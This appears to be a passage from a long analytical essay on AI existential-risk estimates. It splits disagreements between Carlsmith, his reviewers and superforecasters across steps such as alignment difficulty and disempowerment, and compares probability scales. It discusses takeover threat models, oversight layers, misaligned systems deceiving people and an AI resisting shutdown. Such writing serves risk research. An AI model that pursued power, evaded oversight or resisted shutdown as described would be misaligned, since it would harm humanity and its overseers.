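We can keep the shares by going from one person's values to the other's in small, even increments on the log scale, as with Thorstad and Kokotajlo. Each step then contributes the same share of every increment whatever scale we use for the total, so the shares of the log-odds gap equal the ordinary log shares. An analyst can therefore use log-odds to measure the size of a disagreement and log ratios to identify which steps cause it, if they accept that path as the natural one. Moving every step's log-odds evenly would be just as reasonable and would give different shares.

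The survival and log-odds scales can magnify small differences between pessimists' estimates, just as the catastrophe scale can for sceptics' estimates. A pessimist who writes 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes survival ten times less likely, yet few people can tell those two beliefs apart. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as calling all such numbers wild guesses based on gut feeling. A survival ratio of 8,000 is calculated from such numbers, so it is just as imprecise.

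### Lifland's argument for asking how we reach safety

Changing the scale does not change the list of steps. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland argued that the list itself is built around the wrong question, which is how to avoid a bad outcome. He thought people should also ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

He compared this to strategy board games, where players often think about "win conditions", meaning positions from which they would feel confident of winning. For AI, the final win condition would be something like a world in which aligned systems have almost eliminated the chance that anyone creates a misaligned system capable of taking over. An intermediate one might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, less capable AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a lot of alignment research.

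The two questions can logically have the same answer, but Lifland's concern was about how people estimate. Carlsmith's steps lead a reader to imagine a particular system, or set of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity. But lasting safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 98% chance of avoiding disaster, all of them would avoid it only 67% of the time. A reader who pictures one developer may think a high probability of catastrophe is overconfident even when it follows from the number of developers. This is another reason people might avoid numbers near 100%, as Soares complained they do.

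In that example, it is also natural to take the logarithm of the probability of survival. When many independent routes could each cause catastrophe, the probability of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each route, so it has an elasticity of 1 with respect to each of those chances. The probability of catastrophe is a product when a single route requires many things to go wrong. People will find the scale that fits the structure they usually think about more natural.

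Carlsmith replied that a near-optimal future was too broad a goal for his report, since it would bring in the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without an obvious catastrophe, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys a disempowering system was important, and that the report could have emphasised it more. Lifland accepted that the broader question was harder, but thought that even someone analysing only obvious catastrophes had to ask which states are stable enough to prevent them.

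The survival table above gives some support to Lifland. The 15 points that Soares's timelines step contributes are futures in which the dangerous systems have not arrived by 2070, though they may arrive in 2075. Counting these futures as survival is correct for the question Carlsmith asked, which had a deadline, but it is weak evidence that humanity is safe. Despite his worry about the framing, Lifland still got a high estimate, 30%, when he put his own values into Carlsmith's steps. He recommended at least making both kinds of estimate and reconciling them.

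### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by listing ways to avoid it. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the three philosophers describe two ways for each to do so:

| Layer | How humanity survives | Main difficulty, according to the paper |
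|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Rapid progress, with a lot of talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | The whole world must agree although each actor gains from continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Competition for resources, and human attempts to control AI, create conflict |
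| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

They call this a Swiss cheese model, after a way of picturing accident prevention in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Any one working layer is enough. Doom therefore requires all four to fail:

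P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and no alignment)

The paper's totals are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The paper covers a few thousand years, while his estimate runs only to 2070. Its definition of catastrophe also includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI governs and leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

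Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for five imaginary people. Each number below is the chance that a layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
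| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

A sixth person, a hesitant pessimist, gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance. The paper puts the resulting range at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴), since there are four layers and 24% would require five.

The ratio rule still applies, but to the probabilities of failure. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does (90% against 10%), so their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, and each layer accounts for a quarter of the gap. The paper calculates this number correctly but mistakenly states that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely. The optimist's probability of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.4%, a ratio of 2.9.

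Comparing probabilities of success can also misrank the layers by how much they contribute to a disagreement. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan differ by 30 percentage points on both alignment and oversight. Alignment contributes more to the gap between their catastrophe estimates, because their chances of failure differ by a factor of 1.6 for alignment and 1.5 for oversight. Their chances of success differ by a factor of 2.5 for alignment (50% against 20%) and 4 for oversight (40% against 10%), which makes oversight look like the larger disagreement. On a log scale, alignment accounts for 59% of the gap, oversight for 51%, and technical plateau for 7%. Cultural plateau accounts for −17% because the difference there is in the opposite direction.

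The difference follows from the same formula as before. If a safeguard works with probability s, the elasticity of doom with respect to s is −s/(1 − s), which is −0.11 at 10% and −9 at 90%. Raising s from 10% to 10.1% therefore cuts the risk by about 0.1%, while raising it from 90% to 90.9% cuts the risk by 9%.

### Does the survival framing raise the estimate?

Cappelen and colleagues think their framing challenges people who dismiss the risk, because each of them has to name and defend a way humanity could survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says their paper reverses the usual reasoning by first assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways to avoid that outcome.

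Their main numerical conclusion is that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance between them must give alignment and oversight at least a 75% chance between them to stay below 5%, which they consider quite a strong attitude. It is weaker than it sounds, because giving alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already reaches 75%. Giving each of the four layers a 53% chance in the same way puts the risk below 5%, and giving each 69% puts it below 1%. Yudkowsky warned that multiplying middling numbers like these could produce a low total for almost anything.

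In practice, a survival framing doesn't always produce a high estimate of catastrophe either. Bentham's Bulldog described his five stages as things that might prevent doom, and still put the probability of doom at 2.6%.

The result also depends on the strength of the paper's objections to each layer. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper gives no strong reason to doubt the alignment layer. He points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but it doesn't follow that they will destroy humanity. Similarly, an AI system might want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. If he persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability that alignment works from 50% to 90%, the catastrophe estimate would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, which may not be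 true of humans and superintelligent AI. They add that over thousands of years even states pose a serious risk of extinction.

### Grossi on overlapping and missing layers

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but questions which probabilities someone with no information should put into it. Such a person might give every layer a 50% chance of failing and get 6.25%. Grossi objects that other AI systems would probably do much of the oversight of a very powerful AI, which works only if those systems are aligned. The calculation reaches oversight only after alignment has failed, so that kind of oversight is no longer available.

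He therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment fails, only the second type is available, so oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the total becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. He calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is a 50% increase from 6.25%. (Going from 9.4% back to 6.25% would be a 33% decrease.) He then adds a third type of oversight, banning the research, which is also unavailable by that point. With only one of three equally likely types left, oversight fails five times in six, and the total is 10.4%.

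Grossi is right that conditioning can cause errors. A person who estimates oversight in general and then uses that number for the last layer will underestimate doom, just as the traveller did when she used the 16% of all days. But the size of his correction depends on how he divides the possibilities. If we split the methods that don't need aligned AI into three, and treat all four types of oversight as equally likely, the total is 7.8% instead of 9.4%. Grossi relies on assigning equal probabilities in the absence of information, a principle he notes is controversial. His assumptions are also slightly inconsistent. He supposes that aligned AI would always provide oversight, so a 50% chance of alignment implies at least a 50% chance of this kind of oversight, but he assigns it only 25%.

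His other objection is that the four layers may not be the only ways to survive, which would lower the total. The paper itself suggests adding a category for other survival stories. If this catch-all layer has a 50% chance of failing, the total halves to 3.1%. If we then learned that it contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the total would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, so we can state P(doom) only conditionally on it.

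This conclusion seems too strong. Finding that a category has four parts is not a reason to raise its chance of success from 50% to 94%. Someone who thought 50% was right for the whole category should choose probabilities for the parts that combine to 50%. But the uncertainty does carry over fully to the total. If two people's estimates for the catch-all layer differ by a factor of 8, so do their estimates of doom, even if they agree about every layer they can describe.

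Grossi also argues that trying to secure one layer can weaken another. Suppose an accident leads to a ban on AI research, funding for the field disappears, and a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. The people who have to control it will be using outdated methods. As an illustration, a campaign that raised the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 60% would cut the moderate optimist's total by a fifth. If it also lowered the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 35%, the total would instead rise slightly, to 6.5%. An elasticity calculated with all other layers held fixed would not include this effect.

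### Upper and lower bounds

In replies published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues answer a point about missing layers similar to Grossi's, though they do not discuss Grossi. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may leave some out, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it may leave out ways to die. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

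His example of a neglected story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung doubts that a catch-all layer solves the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add a fifth story for worlds with many AI systems, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the model to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but people understand why friends miss parties well enough for the list to be useful. The comparison works only if people understand how a civilisation might survive superintelligent AI similarly well, which is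 in dispute. People have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation live alongside such AI.

A fifth layer with a 20% chance of success would cut everyone's probability of doom by a fifth. The moderate optimist's chance of survival would barely change, rising from 93.75% to 95%, while the pessimist's would rise from 34% to 48%. Overlooking a survival story therefore matters less for sceptics' estimates than for pessimists'.

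The two kinds of bound also hold only if the probabilities in each chain are right, and the true probability lies between them only if both chains describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% do not form a range, because the first is for permanent disempowerment by 2070 and the second is for several kinds of disaster over thousands of years.

### A 2026 estimate that depends on the scale

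*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) uses a longer chain of 11 claims, which the debate host Liron Shapira calls the Doom Train. Each claim is a reason not to expect doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that people will be able to stop a misaligned system. Doom requires all of them to be false. Multiplying the writer's probabilities gives 42.2%, up from 37.5% a year earlier.

The writer then adjusts this figure towards the superforecasters, whose median in a survey that year was a 0.88% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Giving them 60% of the weight yields 0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42%. The writer admits that the weight is arbitrary and that a logarithmic adjustment would have been possible too. The choice of scale makes a large difference:

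| Scale on which the two estimates are averaged (60% to 40%) | Result |
|---|---|
| Log of catastrophe | 4.1% |
| Log-odds | 4.9% |
| Percentage points | 17.4% |
| Log of survival | 20.1% |

If the 60% means a 60% chance that the superforecasters are right and a 40% chance that the chain is, averaging in percentage points is correct, for the same reason as in Bates's survey. If the 60% is a weight for pooling two imperfect opinions, the case for averaging in log-odds is stronger. Either way, the adjustment matters more than the 11 claims do. The writer's final figure rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, a factor of 5.2. The change in the product of the claims explains a factor of only 1.13, or 7% of the increase on a log scale, and almost all of the rest comes from a new way of adjusting the product.

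The essay also divides survival into futures that come close to doom and futures that avoid it by a wide margin. Total survival fell only from 62.5% to 57.8%, but close calls doubled from 7.3% to 14.6%. A single survival number doesn't show that change, which is the kind of thing Lifland wanted forecasters to notice.

### Choosing a scale

When two catastrophe estimates are both below about 10%, their survival probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11, so survival probabilities barely distinguish them. The ratio of the catastrophe probabilities measures the difference well and can be divided exactly among the steps. Most comparisons among Carlsmith's reviewers involve at least one low overall probability of catastrophe, so log ratios suit them.

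When both totals are above 50%, the survival ratio is more informative, and the breakdown by first failed step shows what each person is counting on to avoid catastrophe. Log-odds are better for a group with both sceptics and pessimists, because otherwise disagreements between pessimists will look trivial beside those between sceptics.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that even pessimists still need to measure risk in percentage points when deciding about prevention, because those decisions depend on the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value. A policy that halved the probability of one step would remove 45 points of risk for someone who puts catastrophe at 90% and 49.5 points for someone who puts it at 99%. Those two people should be willing to pay almost the same for it, even though their estimates of the chance of survival differ tenfold.

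## Which steps account for the disagreement in published estimates

### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith's values multiply to 5.1%, and the superforecasters' group medians from May 2023 multiply to 0.21%. The totals differ by a factor of 24.6, which splits as follows:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Share of the log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
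| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 24.6 | 100% |

The disempowerment step accounts for about two thirds of the gap. If the group had given that step 40%, as Carlsmith did, the group's product would have been 1.7%. The catastrophe step has the widest difference in percentage points (55) but only the third-largest share of the gap, because a step's share depends on the ratio between the two estimates. That ratio is 2.4 for catastrophe (95% to 40%) and 8 for disempowerment (40% to 5%).

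The first three steps have negative shares because the superforecasters gave them higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their values for those steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their lower value for high-impact failures reduces the running product to 10.4%, compared with his 13.5%. So they nearly agree with him about the chance that misaligned AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. About 92% of the log gap comes from the last two steps, which concern what happens after that damage.

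Carlsmith said that the superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the catastrophe step, which he considered largely a question of philosophy or ethics. He also suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations matter. Weights are harder to argue about, though he thought good forecasters might have their biggest advantage in setting them.

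The result is fairly similar with the medians from September 2022, when the superforecasters had worked alone. The gap is then only a factor of 5.8, but disempowerment still accounts for the largest share of it at 62%, followed by high-impact failures at 44%. The share from catastrophe falls to 12%, because the median for that step was still 76.5%.

The size of the gap between the group and Carlsmith is less certain, because it depends on which total is used for the group. The group's median for the total was 1%, about five times the product of its medians for the individual steps. Using the 1% would halve the gap on a log scale, and no step accounts for the half that is removed.

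### Two sceptical reviewers

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave Carlsmith's argument an overall probability of about 0.5%, and Garfinkel's answers to the same questions multiply to 0.4%. The two reviewers nearly agree on the total, but they differ from Carlsmith for different reasons.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Share of his gap with Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Share of his gap with Carlsmith |
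|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 0% | 15% | 39% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 28% | 75% | 9% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.52% | factor of 9.9 | 0.41% | factor of 12.7 |

Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with Carlsmith's report. By correction he meant people's ability to contain misaligned systems, which corresponds mostly to the disempowerment step. The disempowerment and catastrophe steps together account for 58% of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. But the timelines step, which he did not list among his main disagreements, accounts for more of the gap than any other single step.

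He expected correction to be easy because, in his view, society already contains powerful agents with bad aims, such as China and Amazon, that keep one another in check. A misaligned AI system would appear among many other advanced systems, including narrow ones built for cyber defence, and people could tell some systems to fight others. Governments could also stop chip shipments or bomb a rogue system's data centres. He thought catastrophe would require either "foom" (a sudden jump in one system's abilities) or many systems deceiving people for years in a correlated way. He gave the catastrophe step only 50% because he expected any uncorrected systems to have subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones.

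Carlsmith replied that the disempowerment step does not require one system to take over. No single human rules the world, and humans compete with one another, but chimpanzees have almost no power compared with humans. In the same way, many misaligned AI systems could keep one another from taking over while people lost influence over all of them. He agreed that people might have other advantages, such as control of computing power, but thought these would mostly delay disempowerment unless someone learned to build aligned systems that could compete. He also doubted that a rogue system would need much of the world's computing power once trained.

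In this exchange, the two men seem to have been partly answering different questions. Aschenbrenner often argued against one system seizing control of everything, and Carlsmith repeatedly pointed out that he was not assuming this. Their estimates for the disempowerment step differ by a factor of 2, and some of that gap could close if they agreed on what the step means. But they also disagreed substantively about how correlated failures would be. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith thought they easily could, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

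The largest part of the gap between Garfinkel's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from alignment difficulty, which Garfinkel put at 15% and Carlsmith at 40%. This fits Garfinkel's comments, since he found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. He was also uneasy about describing AI systems as having objectives, and thought developers might easily be able to select for systems that do not seek power.

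He also had trouble with the meaning of disempowerment. AI systems killing everyone or governing people without any human input would clearly qualify, but he was unsure about a world like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith answered that he would tend to count literal copies of humans as human. If they did not count, and had gained power through trades that people agreed to but would have rejected on reflection, he considered the case borderline. Carlsmith also counted as disempowerment futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lose most of the resources they could otherwise have used, especially in space.

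A reader who leaves out the last kind of future will give disempowerment a lower probability than one who includes it, but may give catastrophe a higher probability, since the remaining outcomes are worse. These differences partly cancel when the probabilities are multiplied. The definition of "advanced capabilities" can similarly shift a disagreement from one step to another. Carlsmith measured them against the world of 2021 so that his argument would allow for a future in which everyone has stronger defences and APS systems gain little power. Someone who assumes that an APS system must be able to overcome those future defences should give a lower probability for timelines and a higher one for disempowerment.

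### A step's share in a whole group

The log-ratio split applies to two people at a time. For a group, we need to know how much each step contributes to the spread of everyone's totals. Variance measures that spread, and covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. We calculate covariance by multiplying each person's differences from the two means, then averaging the products over the group.

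The share of step i is then

share of step i = Cov(log pᵢ, log P) ÷ Var(log P)

where pᵢ is a person's value for the step and P is the product of all that person's values. The shares add up to 1 because covariances add in the same way as the logarithms do:

Cov(log p₁, log P) + … + Cov(log pₙ, log P) = Cov(log p₁ + … + log pₙ, log P) = Cov(log P, log P) = Var(log P)

The last equality holds because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

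A step can therefore vary a lot between people and still have a share of zero. Here are three imaginary forecasters with two steps each:

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10 on the first step, but the person with the high value for that step has the middle total. The people with the highest and lowest totals give the first step the same probability, so it accounts for 0% of the gap between their totals and the second step accounts for 100%.

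For two people, this formula gives the same shares as the log-ratio split. For a larger group, it gives a weighted average of the shares for every possible pair, where each pair's weight is the square of its log gap. A pair whose totals differ by a factor of a million (six orders of magnitude) counts 36 times as much as a pair whose totals differ by a factor of ten. One extreme forecaster can therefore dominate the result, because that person is in many of the pairs with the largest gaps.

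### The superforecasters as a group

Of the 21 superforecasters who worked alone, 19 gave a number above zero for every step. The other two were Expert #2, who entered 0.0% for disempowerment, and Non-expert #8, who skipped a step. The table uses the product of each person's six values, even if the person stated a different total. Two people had extremely low products, so the table also gives the shares without one or both of them.

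| Step | All 19 | Without Expert #8 | Without Expert #1 | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0% | −2% | 2% | 1% |
| Incentives | −2% | −1% | −1% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 3% | 9% | 3% | 15% |
| High-impact failures | 45% | 21% | 63% | 41% |
| Disempowerment | 33% | 39% | 27% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 21% | 33% | 6% | 11% |

The last three steps account for at least 84% of the disagreement in every column, but their order depends on individual experts. The high-impact failures step has the largest share in the full group, mainly because Expert #8 gave it a probability of 0.001%. It falls to third place if Expert #8 is removed. If Expert #1, who gave 0.1% for both disempowerment and catastrophe, is removed instead, it accounts for nearly two thirds of the disagreement. Only 35 of the 171 possible pairs include at least one of these two experts, but those pairs have 65%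 of the total weight.

Disempowerment's share varies least of the three, from 27% to 39%. Disempowerment also accounted for the largest share of the gaps between Carlsmith and the group and between experts and the whole sample in Bates's survey. It is therefore the best-supported answer to which step matters most, although it ranks second in three of the four columns here.

Removing extreme answers has no natural stopping point. If we also remove Expert #10, who gave 0.054% for high-impact failures, that step's share of the disagreement drops from 41% to 27%, and disempowerment has the largest share, at 39%.

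The timelines step, which concerns when APS systems will become possible, accounts for almost none of the disagreement, although the superforecasters' answers range from 5% to 91.5%, a factor of 18. The correlation between the logarithm of this step and the logarithm of the total catastrophe estimate is 0.01. The two superforecasters with the lowest values for timelines, 5% and 9%, had totals of 0.1% and 0.04%, both fairly near the middle of the group. Expert #1 and Non-expert #10 gave timelines 80% and 90%, but their totals were among the three lowest.

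Nine of the 19 forecasters gave the catastrophe step a probability of at least 95%, and six gave it 20% or less. Most forecasters differ little on this step, but the rest differ from them by factors of 5 or more. About three quarters of this step's share of the disagreement in the full group comes from Expert #1, whose 0.1% is nearly a thousand times lower than the typical answer.

If Experts #4 and #9 misread the later questions and gave overall probabilities, converting their answers to conditional ones raises Expert #4's total by a factor of about 700. It hardly changes each step's share of the disagreement, because those shares depend mostly on people with even lower totals. The share for high-impact failures falls from 45% to 43%, disempowerment stays at 33%, and catastrophe falls from 21% to 20%. The correction would still greatly change a comparison between Expert #4 and one other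 person.

### The reviewers as a group

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about different steps. The same calculation for the nine who gave a usable number for every step gives these shares:

| Step | All nine | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

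The first column mostly shows how Thorstad differs from everyone else, because the eight pairs that include Thorstad have 88% of the total weight. It is therefore almost the same as the split between Kokotajlo and Thorstad.

The other eight reviewers' totals range from 0.4% to 43.5%, and no single step explains most of that spread. Alignment difficulty accounts for a quarter of it, compared with 3% of the spread among the superforecasters, and timelines accounts for a fifth. Unlike the superforecasters, reviewers who gave higher probabilities at one step tended to give higher ones at the others. The two with the lowest totals, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, also had the lowest values for timelines.

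Each step's share of the disagreement depends on who is in the group, and neither group was a random sample. These results therefore don't justify concluding that timelines, or any other step, don't matter to disagreements about AI risk in general.

### Why some answers were so low

Expert #8 was certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that aligned ones would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, but gave a probability of 0.001% that such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. These answers are consistent if, for example, Expert #8 believed that developers will recognise the danger and never deploy the systems widely, or that people will stop any harmful system early. Expert #8 declined to publish the review, so outsiders cannot check which belief led to the 0.001% estimate, which influences the group's result more than any other number.

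Expert #10's 0.054% is the average of the answers under two definitions of "strategic awareness", so neither answer can be above 0.108%. The ambiguity of the term therefore cannot explain the low value.

Other people's answers depended more on how they read the question. Non-expert #8 answered the catastrophe step with either below 0.5% or 5%, at least a tenfold difference. Non-expert #10 gave a total of either 20% or around zero, although that person's six values multiply to 0.0002%. These people seem to have been unsure what the survey was asking as well as what would happen. Calculating a log ratio from just one of each person's answers would count confusion about the question as disagreement about AI.

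Expert #1 probably did mean the pair of 0.1% answers as conditional probabilities, because the total this forecaster stated, 0.000009%, is close to the product of the six values. As conditional probabilities, the answers mean that disempowerment is very unlikely even after a trillion dollars of damage, and that if nearly all of humanity did permanently lose power, this would almost certainly not be a catastrophe. The second claim is unusual. If both answers were instead overall probabilities, the forecaster would have thought that disempowerment and catastrophe were equally likely, so that one would almost always mean the other. The total would then be 0.1%, about 10,000 times as high as the product.

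One reviewer, Aschenbrenner, argued at length that people would easily correct misaligned systems, yet he gave the disempowerment step 20%, half of Carlsmith's value. The superforecasters' median was 5%, and several individuals gave 1% or less. A written argument can show which step a person doubts, but people with similar doubts may choose very different numbers. When the numbers are small, that choice accounts for most of the disagreement on a log scale.

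### Zeros, rounding and very small numbers

Excluding Expert #2 because of a zero probably removes the most sceptical forecaster. Expert #2 gave 10%, 100%, 60%, 1%, 0.0% and 5%. If the 0.0% was rounded, the unrounded answer could be anything below 0.05%. Even at 0.05%, the product would be 0.0000015%, slightly lower than Expert #8's and the lowest in the group.

We can include this person by replacing the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. With 0.05%, the high-impact failures step accounts for 40% of the disagreement and the disempowerment step for 36%. With one in a million, the shares are 31% and 48%. As the replacement gets closer to zero, the disempowerment step's share approaches 100%, whatever the other 19 people believe.

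Estimates just above zero cause a milder version of the same problem. If Expert #8had written 0.1% for high-impact failures instead of 0.001%, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point, that step's share in the group of 19 would have fallen from 45% to 30%, and disempowerment would have had the largest share at 39%.

The survey was not designed to measure such fine differences. Aschenbrenner and the other reviewers were asked for "a loose sense" of their views on imprecise claims and encouraged to think of a probability as a choice between two bets. If you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when a claim turns out to be true, you think the claim is less than 10% likely. To distinguish 0.001% from 0.1% this way, a reviewer would have to imagine dice with 100,000 sides and 1,000 sides. Few people have made enough choices at such odds to know which bet they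 would prefer.

The format of a question can also have an enormous effect on estimates of very small probabilities. According to a reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about a long-run forecasting tournament, the tournament's report found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest totals from Carlsmith's reviewers, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude. The commenter took the finding as very strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. A percentage suggests numbers from 1 to 99, while odds may suggest much smaller chances. The commenter asked whether superforecasters and experts would show the same effect. They might be less sensitive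 to format, since they have more practice with probabilities, but the finding is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.001% and 0.1%.

Setting a minimum value is a partial remedy. If we count every answer below 1% as 1%, five values among the 19 superforecasters change, and we can include Expert #2. Disempowerment then accounts for 36% of the disagreement, high-impact failures for 30%, catastrophe for 23% and timelines for 7%. These results depend less on any one person's answers, and most of the disagreement still comes from the last three steps.

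However, the 1% minimum is arbitrary, and it would misrepresent someone with a good argument for a much lower number. If a person believes a step has a one in 100,000 chance, the minimum raises that person's total by a factor of 1,000. An analyst who uses a minimum should therefore report the shares with and without it and name the people whose answers it changes.

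## Whether settling a step would shrink the disagreement

Carlsmith's total is about 25 times the superforecasters' final one, and the disempowerment step accounts for most of that gap. But a step's share of the gap describes only current estimates. If events settled a step for both sides, their totals could move closer together or further apart. They would move further apart if events confirmed the steps that could be confirmed first.

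### Settling one step at a time

Suppose developers build affordable APS systems and the incentives to build them are obvious, so both sides raise the first two steps to 100%. Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%, and the superforecasters' rises from 0.21% to 0.29%. The ratio between the totals grows to 34. The superforecasters' total rises proportionally less because their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* already gave the two steps a combined probability of 72%, compared with Carlsmith's 52%.

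Agreeing on a step divides the ratio between two people's totals by the ratio between their old values for that step, whatever value they agree on. If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, their total would rise to 1.7%, and his would be 3.1 times as high. The ratio would also fall to 3.1 if he adopted their 5%, or if both moved to 100%. But the difference between their totals would be 3.5 percentage points if they agreed on 40%, 0.4 if they agreed on 5%, and 8.7 if they agreed on 100%.

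| Step that both sides treat as certain | Carlsmith's total | Superforecasters' total | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 4.9 |
| Timelines | 7.9% | 0.26% | 30 | 7.6 |
| Incentives | 6.4% | 0.23% | 28 | 6.2 |
| Alignment difficulty | 12.8% | 0.36% | 36 | 12.5 |
| High-impact failures | 7.9% | 0.84% | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Disempowerment | 12.8% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 8.7 |
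| Catastrophe | 5.4% | 0.52% | 10 | 4.9 |

Setting the disempowerment step to 100% makes the ratio between the two estimates much smaller. But it nearly doubles the gap in percentage points, because Carlsmith's total rises by 7.7 points and the superforecasters' total by only 4.0.

A step that would widen the disagreement if it proved true can still end it if it proves false. For example, if APS systems were still unaffordable in 2070, both totals for this route would fall to zero.

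Measurements of AI capabilities and commercial use can confirm the first two steps while people still disagree about the rest. But nobody can observe whether a trillion dollars of damage leads to disempowerment until the damage has happened. If the early evidence favours Carlsmith's premises, it will mostly confirm steps that the superforecasters already considered more likely than he did.

### Evidence that affects several steps

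These calculations change one step and hold the others fixed, but evidence often affects several. If a system resisted its developers' attempts to shut it down, for example, someone might raise their estimates for all of the last four steps except catastrophe.

Suppose Carlsmith and the superforecasters both see evidence that doubles the odds of high-impact failures. Carlsmith's probability for that step rises from 65% to 79% and the superforecasters' from 25% to 40%, which reduces the gap between their catastrophe estimates from a factor of 25 to 19. If the same evidence also doubles the odds of disempowerment, the gap falls to 14. If the evidence instead halves the odds of high-impact failures alone, the gap widens to 32.

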